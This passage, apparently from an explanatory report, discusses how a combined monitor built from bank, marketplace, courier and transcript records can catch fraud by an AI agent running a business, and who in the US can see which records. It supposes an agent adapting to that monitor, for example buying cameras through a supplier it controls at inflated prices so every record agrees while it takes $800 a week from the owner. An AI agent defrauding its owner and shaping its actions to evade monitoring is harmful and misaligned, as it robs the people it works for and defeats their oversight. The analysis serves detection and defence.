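Agents can also adapt to a combined monitor, which is a harder problem. Aurora assumed that laundering patterns stay the same over time. Hertha tested new patterns, and even with shared data, the banks found only 41 percent of the accounts involved, compared with 57 percent for familiar patterns. An agent might look for a fraud that leaves all four records of a sale in agreement, which would be another case of displacement.

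For example, the camera agent could buy real cameras through a supplier it controls, at $130 each instead of $110. The payments, stock, parcels and buyers would all match, and the agent would take $800 a week from the owner. The owner could detect this by comparing prices with other wholesalers, or by asking why weekly profit had fallen from $1,200 to $400. This fraud brings in much less than the $4,800 the agent gained by sending nothing, and the agent still has to buy and ship real cameras. A combined monitor may therefore limit how much an agent can steal even when it can't stop all theft.

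### Who may see the combined picture

No one automatically receives all the records. The table describes the position in the United States.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the business | The agent's log and the business's own bank, marketplace and courier records | Other businesses' records; any suspicious activity report |
| Developer of the agent | Transcripts, if it runs the agent and its contract allows access | Bank and courier records, unless the owner shares them |
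| Bank | Its customers' payments, and some information from other banks | Transcripts and most delivery records |
| Authorities | Reports from many banks, and other records they obtain by legal process | Most transcripts and courier records, until they open a case |

US law lets registered financial institutions share information with one another to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. More than 7,200 have registered, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025 mentioned such sharing, according to FinCEN. Law enforcement agencies can also ask FinCEN to find a suspect's accounts across thousands of institutions. They made 1,065 such requests that year. Each request required credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering, so one camera shop with a few dozen complaints would be unlikely to prompt one.

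The owner is therefore best placed to check a single agent, and can do so without sharing customers' data with anyone new. But an owner can't see fraud that the agent runs through other people's accounts, and may not want to look if the business seems to be making money. In those cases the marketplace and the banks would have to notice the fraud from their own records.
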